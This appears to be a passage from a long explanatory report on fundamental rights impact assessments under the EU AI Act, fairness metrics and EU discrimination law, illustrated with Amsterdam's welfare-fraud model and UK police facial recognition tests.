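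Mantelero acknowledged in an interview with APDCAT that the results depend on the assessor's skill and judgement. In *A case study of the FRIA project*, Trasarti, Savella and Pratesi (2025) tested a prototype that supports and partly automates the assessment, using an AI hiring system as their case. Such software can help a little by making sure that nobody skips a right and that the ratings are always combined in the same way, but a person still has to choose between "medium" and "high".

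The council could reduce the problem by deciding before the trial what each level means, for example that exposure includes everyone the tool scores. It could also keep both sets of ratings in the file. A single agreed "medium" would hide the disagreement, which is probably the most useful thing an authority could learn from the assessment.

### Other methods: scoring, consultation and stopping

The Council of Europe has its own method, HUDERIA, which its committee on AI adopted in November 2024 to accompany the AI treaty. It covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, and is not binding. An organisation begins by analysing the context to see whether the system needs a full assessment. It then consults the people affected, assesses the risks and draws up a plan to reduce them, and repeats the process as the system changes.

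HUDERIA's criteria are close to Mantelero's. Assessors consider a harm's scale, scope, probability and reversibility. The larger difference is that HUDERIA makes consultation a separate part of the process. Assessors identify who has a stake in the system and consider how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice, then decide whom to consult and how. The council, for example, might talk to a group for disabled jobseekers before the trial. The group might point out that some applicants use a CV format that the tool cannot read, a problem that comparing women and men would not reveal.

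The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published a guide to Article 27 in December 2025, mainly for public authorities. It has five phases and includes a questionnaire. ECNL's announcement, *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist "strong and inherently dangerous". The Danish institute's earlier *Analysing Impacts* (2020) gives an idea of its approach to scoring. It belongs to a tradition, going back to the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, in which severity largely determines what an organisation deals with first. A grave but unlikely harm therefore keeps its priority more easily than it would if likelihood and severity counted equally.

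None of these methods has a rating that automatically stops a deployment. ECNL comes closest in principle, since it insists that the assessment must inform the decision to deploy, "not merely justify" it afterwards. HUDERIA leaves the decision to the organisation and national law, although the treaty obliges states to consider whether they need to ban certain uses.

Mantelero's note has more force in EU-funded research, the setting it was written for. Researchers there must pass an ethics review, and according to Rijo, reviewers who follow the note's checklist ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one. These reviewers are outsiders who can delay the funding. The council, by contrast, will judge its own assessment of a tool it already wants to buy.

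### What organisations do now

Most organisations have little experience of assessing effects on fundamental rights. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews in five EU countries with people who develop, use or study high-risk AI. None of the interviewees assessed these effects in a structured way. They paid most attention to privacy, data protection and discrimination, and many relied on human reviewers to catch other problems. Other Charter rights hardly came up, even though a system that helps decide on benefits or asylum can easily affect, for example, the right to an effective remedy.

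The study is too small to show how common structured assessment is. FRA did not draw the 38 at random, and even in a random sample of that size, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. FRA also relied on interviews and did not examine the interviewees' systems, so it may have missed a colleague's work that an interviewee forgot. The interviews took place before Article 27 applied, when organisations had less reason to have a procedure. The study is therefore better evidence of the starting point than of how deployers will behave once they have an official template.

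The evidence of a narrow focus on data protection and discrimination is more convincing, because other work supports it. Mantelero's note reports that data protection assessments give limited attention to other rights, although the law has always required them to cover risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments*, which proposes a four-phase method, finds a similar gap in the official guidance. Mantelero thinks the problem comes partly from the categories of data protection law. Someone who works through headings such as "storage limitation" and "accuracy" may produce a thorough document without considering whether the tool discriminates.

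### Whether assessments change decisions

Critics expect Article 27 to produce mere paperwork, because a council that has already signed a contract has an incentive to write something plausible for each of the six required elements and submit it. Defenders reply that the duty at least forces the council to make choices and record them. Both can happen, and the evidence on which is more common is poor.

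Data protection assessments have been compulsory in the EU since 2018, which should be long enough to study their effects, but organisations do not have to publish them. Outsiders therefore rarely learn what the assessors found or whether anyone acted on it. The assessments that become public may also be unrepresentative, because if a manager drops a project in its first month because of an assessment, there will probably be no file for researchers to find.

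South Wales Police wrote a data protection assessment before using live facial recognition in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the assessment deficient because the police had wrongly assumed that they were not infringing the right to privacy. The court also found that the police had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The assessment did not prevent unlawful use of the system, but it gave the judges a written record of the police's reasoning, which made the error easier to identify.

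Canada has gone further in attaching consequences to the result. Since 2020, federal departments that automate administrative decisions have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. Systems at the highest level also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments must publish their answers. Mantelero highlights a question about whether the department considered a non-automated alternative. Article 27 includes no such question.

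The points system has the weakness that Mantelero's method avoids, because a department can reduce its legal obligations by giving better answers about its own safeguards. A system with 55% of the possible impact points belongs to the third level. But if the department also earns at least 80% of the points for protective measures, the rules deduct 15% from the impact score. That moves the system down to the second level, where a human no longer has to make the decision.

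Coverage has also been a problem. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University counted about 300 AI and automated tools across the Canadian government, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The rule does not apply to all of those tools, so the shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest, but they still show that a public register can be far from complete several years after publication became compulsory.

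None of this shows how often an assessment changes a decision. To find out, someone would have to record what an organisation planned before the assessment and compare it with what it did afterwards, ideally also tracking similar organisations that had not yet done one. The AI Office's trial of the template could provide part of this evidence with little extra work if the Office asked each volunteer to write down its plans first.

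The defenders' argument is strongest when somebody outside the organisation reads the result. If the council writes that it knew of a 5-point gap and went ahead, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use that statement against it. The authority will receive the completed template, and public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. But Article 27 does not require the council to publish the full text. The penalties are also uncertain, because the Act's list of EU-wide fines, as adopted in 2024, covers breaches of a deployer's duties under Article 26 but not Article 27, so any fine depends on national law.

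Because outsiders may read the assessment, councils also have an incentive not to test. A council that runs a trial and finds a gap between women and men has to explain it. Had it skipped the trial, it could truthfully have written that it knew of no difference. As long as Article 27 does not require deployers to test, a more careful council may end up with a worse-looking assessment.

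## Testing for discrimination with fairness metrics

The council's trial compared how often the CV tool screened out qualified women and qualified men, which is one fairness metric. The council could instead have compared the share of all women and all men that the tool selected, or the share of the selected women and men who were qualified. A tool can do well on one metric and badly on another, so a claim that a system "passed a fairness test" means little until the reader knows which metric the tester used.

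### Four rates and the metrics built on them

Suppose a larger employer tests a similar tool on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Recruiters read every CV without seeing the tool's scores, and judge 50% of the first group and 20% of the second to be qualified. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
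| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants that the tool selects) | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate (share of qualified applicants that it selects) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of unqualified applicants that it selects) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision (share of selected applicants who are qualified) | 89% | 67% |

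The common fairness metrics compare these rates between groups:

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means equal selection rates.
- Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates.
- Error rate balance, also called equalised odds, means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.
- Predictive parity means equal precision.

This tool achieves error rate balance exactly but fails both demographic parity and predictive parity. Its maker could truthfully advertise equal error rates, while a critic could point out that an applicant from the first group is almost twice as likely to get through.

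For a hiring tool, the true positive rate most closely reflects the most important harm, a qualified person losing a chance. In the council's first trial, this rate was 85% for women and 90% for men. If a welfare office uses a tool to pick people for fraud investigations, the false positive rate matters more because being selected is itself the harm.

The best-known pass mark for selection rates comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, under which agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Here the ratio is 24/45, or 0.53, so the tool clearly fails. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and it can give odd results when most people are selected. A tool that selects 96% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects the second group five times as often.

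A provider cannot guarantee a pass by deleting the column for sex or ethnicity, since other data may reveal the same thing. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) connects the four-fifths rule to how well someone could guess an applicant's group from the remaining data. Its theorem shows that a tool built on that data and selecting 24% of the disadvantaged group cannot fail the rule if every method of guessing has an average error above 47%. Tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. Meeting this condition would prove that the tool passes, but few sets of CVs could meet it, because first names, hobbies and career gaps all give clues.

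### Why one tool cannot pass every test

The conflict in the example comes from arithmetic. Call the share of a group that is qualified its base rate, *p*. Out of all applicants in the group, the tool selects a share *p* × TPR who are qualified and a share (1 − *p*) × FPR who are not, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing the second share by the first must give (1 − precision)/precision, because precision is the qualified part of everyone selected. Rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the problem:

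FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

For the first group this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10, and for the second it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. Because the base rates differ, the first factor is four times as large in the first group as in the second, so precision must differ if the error rates are equal.

The employer could instead require equal precision. To reach 89% precision in the second group while still selecting 80% of its qualified members, the tool would have to cut that group's false positive rate to 2.5%, selecting 20 unqualified people instead of 80. But the group's selection rate would then fall to 18%, and the ratio between the two groups' selection rates would fall to 0.40. Improving predictive parity would therefore make the tool do even worse on the four-fifths rule.

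When two groups have equal error rates, the gap in their selection rates equals the gap in their base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), here 0.30 × 0.70, or 21 percentage points. This selection gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) derives the same result. An employer that raised the second group's selection rate to 45% would have to select at least 250 unqualified people from that group, because only 200 of its members are qualified.

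Predictive parity and error rate balance are compatible if the base rates are equal. They are also compatible if the tool never selects an unqualified person, because precision is then 100% in both groups. If base rates differ and rejections must also be equally reliable across groups, the tool must make no errors of either kind. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) states this condition in a theorem it takes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016). If 50% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified, even a perfect tool would select them at those rates, so better prediction cannot by itself produce equal selection rates.

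The conflict is also mild when the base rates are close. If 45% of the second group were qualified, the same error rates would give selection rates of 45% for the first group and 41.5% for the second, with precision of 89% and 87%. Many employers could accept those differences. Before a provider argues that it had to choose between metrics for mathematical reasons, it should show how far apart the base rates are.

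Chouldechova wrote during a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had objected that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, answered that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Even if COMPAS had equal precision for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference in base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

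### When the answer key is biased

Three of the four rates depend on somebody's judgement of who is qualified. Suppose 40% of the second group, or 400 people, were qualified, but the recruiters recognised only 200 of them because they undervalued foreign diplomas. A tool trained on similar judgements selects 160 of those 200. It treats the other 200 like unqualified applicants and selects 10% of them, or 20. Its true positive rate for the group is then 180 out of 400, or 45%, but the employer would still measure 80%.

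Comparing error rates cannot reveal bias in the recruiters' judgements, because the test treats them as correct. Selection rates can be calculated without those judgements, so they are worth reporting even for a tool designed to have equal error rates. The employer could also ask a second panel to regrade a sample of rejected CVs, or look at how people with foreign diplomas perform once hired.

COMPAS has the same weakness if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, because records of reoffending depend on arrests.

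### How discrimination law differs from a metric

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. A hiring tool that marks applicants down for being women does this. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. For example, a tool that marks down any applicant with career gaps may discriminate indirectly against women.

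A claimant can prove direct discrimination without group statistics. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates on grounds of sex, even if all the other candidates were women. If a CV-screening tool rejected every applicant who mentioned a pregnancy but selected enough other women to equalise selection rates between men and women, the women rejected for pregnancy would still have a claim.

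Statistics matter more for indirect discrimination, but the courts have not fixed a threshold. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. A year later, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted and disadvantaged women. The judges still upheld the rule because they accepted the government's justification.

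Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that EU law deliberately leaves judges to decide case by case whom to compare, how much disadvantage is too much and which evidence to admit. The judges' answers depend on the type of harm and the history of the group. They call this approach "contextual equality" and conclude that no existing metric captures it reliably. They also warn that the flexibility lets a company choose the metric on which its system looks best.

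They therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard measure for courts to start from. The tester first checks whether a group's share of the rejected applicants is larger than its share of the selected ones. In the example, the second group makes up 58% of the rejected and 35% of the selected, a disparity of 23 points. The tester then repeats the comparison among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. When qualified and unqualified applicants are compared separately, the whole disparity disappears, because the second group makes up 29% of both the rejected and the selected among the qualified, and 62% of both among the unqualified.

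Whether a disparity should disappear when only equally qualified people are compared depends on whether "qualified" is a legitimate basis for the comparison. If the employer counts an unbroken career as a qualification, that comparison would hide the disadvantage that the applicants complain about. Wachter and colleagues leave it to judges to decide whether the basis is legitimate, and intend the measure only to standardise the evidence.

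A later paper, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), finds that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave their value judgements implicit. For example, equal true positive rates make sense as a goal only for someone who trusts the judgement of who is qualified. Someone who thinks past discrimination caused the difference in base rates has more reason to ask for equal selection rates.

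Improving a system's result on a fairness metric can create a legal problem. As *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains, the most accurate way to equalise selection rates generally uses the protected characteristic to set a different cut-off for each group. An employer that did this for sex would treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. The Court has since accepted more flexible preferences, but an automatic lower cut-off for one sex would be hard to defend.

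No value of any fairness metric proves that a tool is lawful. A tool with a ratio of 1.0 can directly discriminate against individuals, and an employer may be able to justify a ratio of 0.53. However, a large unexplained gap can be a fact from which a court may presume discrimination. If the claimant establishes such facts, the employer has to prove that there was no discrimination.

The AI Act does not specify the missing number. Its main rule on bias, Article 10(2)(f), requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. *It's complicated* (2025) interprets this as at least some link to discrimination law, so providers also face that law's open questions. The word "fairness" does not settle those questions, because its meaning as a legal term remains unclear, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's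 *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026).

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a tool selects 20% of one group and 15% of another. The number of people a tester needs in each group depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, usually 80%. These choices enter the formula as 1.96 and 0.84:

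*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900 per group

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, so telling 20% from 17.5% takes about 3,800 people per group.

If a minority makes up 2% of applicants, an employer needs about 45,000 applications to find 900 of its members. Roughly 20,000 to 25,000 applications would be enough, because fewer minority applicants are needed when the majority group is very large and adds almost no uncertainty. The council expects 2,000 applications, about 40 of them from that minority. At selection rates of 15% and 20%, 6 of the 40 would be selected if the minority were disadvantaged and 8 if it were treated equally.

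Measuring true positive rates takes still more applicants, because the rates include only qualified people. If 20% of a group is qualified, finding 900 qualified members takes 4,500 applicants from that group. A firm that sells the same tool to fifty councils could pool their results, and for small minorities this may be the only practical test. However, the pooled result would be weak evidence about any single council.

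In very large samples, by contrast, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. With a million applicants per group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant, although a court might well regard it as trivial.

Testers also usually make several comparisons. If a tool treats everyone equally and a tester makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Using a 0.5% level for each comparison brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of people needed per group from 900 to about 1,500. A tester who keeps the old sample size will miss more real differences. Missing an unlawful disadvantage seems worse than raising a false alarm, so it may be better to keep the 5% level and repeat the test on new applicants wherever a gap appears.

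### Overlapping groups and missing data

A tool can treat women and men equally, and two ethnic groups equally, while disadvantaging people who belong to a particular combination. Suppose that equal numbers of people from four groups apply:

| Selection rate | Women | Men | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnic majority | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Ethnic minority | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

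Minority women do 20 points worse than majority women, but the totals show no difference. Finding such gaps requires splitting the data further. Splitting the council's data by two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status gives 80 combinations, with an average of 25 people in each. A tester can avoid some of this splitting by choosing a few combinations in advance, for example those where a local organisation has reported problems.

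The law is also less clear for combinations of grounds. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination based on a combination of age and sexual orientation when neither ground was enough alone. The EU's 2023 pay transparency directive covers combinations of sex with other grounds, but only for pay. A provider could therefore find a large gap for minority women and be unsure whether these women have a claim as a combined group.

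Often nobody has recorded the applicants' ethnicity. An employer can ask applicants to volunteer it, but those who answer may differ from those who refuse. Some testers guess it from names or addresses instead, and wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 20% and 15%, the groups are the same size, and the guesses are wrong for a fifth of each group. The measured rates would be 19% and 16%. The measured gap would be 3 points instead of 5, and detecting it would take about 2,500 people per group instead of 900.

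### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, which makes discrimination by sex or age easier to test for and may be one reason testers often test only for these two.

The AI Act adds an exception for bias testing. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use the prohibited categories to detect and correct bias where this was "strictly necessary". They first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the data, avoid passing it to others and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extended the permission to deployers and kept the test of strict necessity.

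The number of records that are "strictly necessary" is partly a statistical question. A provider that wants to detect a 5-point gap can cite the calculation above to justify collecting the ethnicity of about 900 people per group, but would struggle to justify 100,000. The European standards bodies may not help much with this. James Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for the bias standard, marked Article 10(5) as "not being standardised currently" in his slides (Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

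A cautious council may decide that the simplest way to comply with data protection law is to collect no data on ethnicity. It then cannot find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority.

### The draft standard on bias

Article 10 leaves most of the technical detail to standards. In its 2023 request, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for procedures to detect and address bias, including discrimination through proxies. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubted this would work because they expected a standard either too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and values involved. They also questioned whether technical bodies have the legitimacy to settle such matters.

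The result so far is prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026. The catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists its scope as assessing and treating bias in data and system design, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. This is an awkward way to define which bias to address, since discrimination can be unlawful whether or not the employer wanted it.

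Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, sets out the main steps. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the Charter, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. It chooses a metric for each risk and justifies the choice. It sets its tolerances before testing and records everything in a "bias profile" that becomes part of the technical documentation. According to the draft, a provider cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

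In one entry of the profile for the council's CV tool, the provider might list women as a group at risk and choose the true positive rate as the metric, because the main harm is that qualified women lose a chance of a job. It might then allow a gap of at most 5 percentage points. Once the provider has written this down, it cannot run twenty comparisons and report only the three that look best. But it can still choose a generous tolerance at the start. The draft on risk management has the same weakness.

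The draft also reverses the usual burden of proof in statistics. According to Napolitano, a provider has to show that its system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until a test shows otherwise. In the council's second trial, the interval for the gap between qualified women and men ran from about −3.4 to +5.4 points. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, and the firm could call that a pass. But if the firm has to show that the gap is below 5 points, the trial fails, because a gap of 5.4 points is still plausible.

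Small trials then count against the provider, as they should. If a tool wrongly screens out 15% of qualified people in both groups, the provider needs about 800 qualified people per group for an 80% chance of showing that any disadvantage is below 5 percentage points. Showing that it is below 2 points takes about 5,000 per group. Because stricter tolerances require much more data, providers with little data have a reason to choose loose ones. An authority that reads a bias profile should check whether the provider chose the tolerance to protect applicants or to suit its sample size.

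The draft standard prEN 18283 requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For a CV tool, the output is the score and the outcome is who gets an interview or a job. Suppose the tool selects half of the women and half of the men, and recruiters then interview 20% of the selected men and 14% of the selected women. The output is equal, but 10% of all men and 7% of all women get an interview, a ratio of 0.7. The tool may have contributed to the gap, for example by ranking the selected men higher, or the recruiters may have caused it. Only someone who follows applicants to the interview stage would notice the gap, and the provider usually lacks those records. The council has them, but the draft leaves the choice of metric and tolerance to the provider.

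If the Commission cites the final standard in the Official Journal, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Napolitano objects that providers share the bias profile only with the authorities, so a rejected applicant would not see it.

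## What discrimination tests have found in systems in use

The council's CV tool is an invented example, but testers have published detailed results for a few real systems. Amsterdam tested its own model for detecting welfare fraud. A state laboratory tested the face recognition software that British police use. Campaigners tested job advertising on Facebook without access to the algorithm.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

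In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that gave each welfare application a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people at home. The model used 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

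Amsterdam wanted to know whether its welfare fraud model would wrongly flag some groups more often than others. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Most public information about the results comes from a joint investigation by three newsrooms. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the investigation's methods. The city gave the journalists its code, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and gave them the totals for eight demographic characteristics.

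The original model's results for nationality show how much depends on the metric:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the false positive share, in the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. On the false positive rate, in the third row, they were 70% more likely, while on the last measure Dutch applicants did worse.

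The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating. If the city had equalised the false positive share at 15%, the false positive rate would still have been about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. The model would have passed the city's test, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have remained about 30% more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch one.

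The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they tended instead to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 cases from non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 from Western applicants. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as 1.167 gives 52.5 in both groups, so the model no longer learns that non-Western applicants have more problems. Adjustments of this kind almost eliminated the gap in the false positive share, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for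 this second gap, which Lighthouse found only later.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city in March 2022 that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the corrected model could treat migrants as a whole fairly and still treat migrant women unfairly. The city went ahead with the pilot, and its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the advantages and cited the bias analysis.

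In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants, so the model's threshold for flagging was probably too low. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 12.2% of 800 women and 10% of 800 men, the 95% interval for the gap would be about −0.9 to +5.3 points, which includes zero. If the rates had been 24.4% and 20%, the interval would be about 0.3 to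 8.5 points, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

The published accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse reports that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that a person reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the city could not tell whether its caseworkers would have treated these applicants more fairly.

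The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The city then went back to its caseworkers, although it had found them biased too. It repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

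Amsterdam's tests worked as intended, since the city found a problem while few people had been affected and then stopped using the model. But if it had run only the first round of tests and then corrected the model, it would have had a reassuring report on a model that produced new disparities in use.

### Face recognition and the duty to check

The UK is outside the EU, but its courts and laboratories have examined the same question in unusual detail. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff that included him. In the 2020 judgment that faulted the force's data protection assessment, the Court of Appeal also held that the force had broken the public sector equality duty by not properly checking the software for bias. That duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect protected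 groups.

The judges rejected all three of the force's answers. The supplier had given assurances about its training data but would not disclose the data, and the court held that a public body cannot delegate its duty to a supplier. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but that did not establish whether the software was biased. The force had also analysed the matches, but it had deleted the data on everyone else who walked past, so it did not know how many people of each group the cameras had scanned. For example, two false matches would be a rate of 0.4% among 500 black passers-by but 0.04% among 5,000 white ones.

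The violation the judges found in *Bridges* was a failure to check the software for bias. They did not find that the software was biased, although Napolitano cites the case as an example of a biased system.

A year later the Home Office funded a test of the NEC software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test and reported it in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). Volunteers walked through the crowds at five live police operations in London and Cardiff, and the laboratory later replayed the video against its own lists of faces. The testers knew who the volunteers were and how often each had passed the cameras, which solved the problem in *Bridges*.

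The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, it recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the list and wrongly matched about 1 in 6,000 passers-by who were not. The recognition rate did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity. It was lower for people under 20 (83%, against 90% for older people), partly because many of them came on the busiest day and taller people hid them from the camera.

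To test for false matches, Mansfield used a much larger list of 178,000 faces. No volunteers had false matches above a threshold of 0.64. At 0.6, seven did, with no significant difference between groups. At 0.58 and below, significantly more black volunteers had false matches than white or Asian volunteers. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of at least 0.6.

However, only seven people had false matches. About 28% of the roughly 400 volunteers were black. If four of the seven had been black, black volunteers would have been more than three times as likely as the others to have a false match, yet chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" at 0.6 therefore does not rule out a difference that would matter.

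The Metropolitan Police used the 0.6 threshold in 2024–25. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts were correct, so the false alert rate was very low. To answer the question in *Bridges*, one would also need to know who the ten people wrongly flagged were and how many people from each group had walked past the cameras.

### How the threshold changes the error rates

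The second test covered a different use, in which police compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They do this about 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec software that runs these searches, using photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images with equal numbers from each group.

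The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. In the second group, any result above the threshold is a false match.

| Threshold | Correct match found | False matches: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
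| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The software usually gives photographs of two different people a low similarity score, but a few pairs score high. It evidently gives higher scores to pairs of different black women than to pairs of different white men. A very high threshold excludes both kinds of pair. As police lower the threshold, pairs of black women start to pass first. At a threshold low enough for many pairs of white men to pass, most searches for black women return somebody.

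The size of the disparity depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Between 0.80 and 0.70, the gap between black and white people grows from about 5 to 39 percentage points, but the ratio falls from more than 100 to about 4. The ratio at 0.80 is very imprecise because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but creates another disparity. The software then finds 98% of the Asian people who are in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people. A lower rate may help suspects, but it is a disadvantage when police are trying to identify a missing person.

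False matches mainly affect people whose custody photographs are in the database, because a false match can make one of them a suspect. Who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for, so the laboratory weighted its searches to match police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates but only about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29% of the top false candidates, compared with 69% of arrests.

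The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test does not state the threshold that police use, but it gives a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting. On the laboratory's figures, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large. The Home Office describes this as a bias "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had lobbied successfully to use the system despite knowing about the bias, because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

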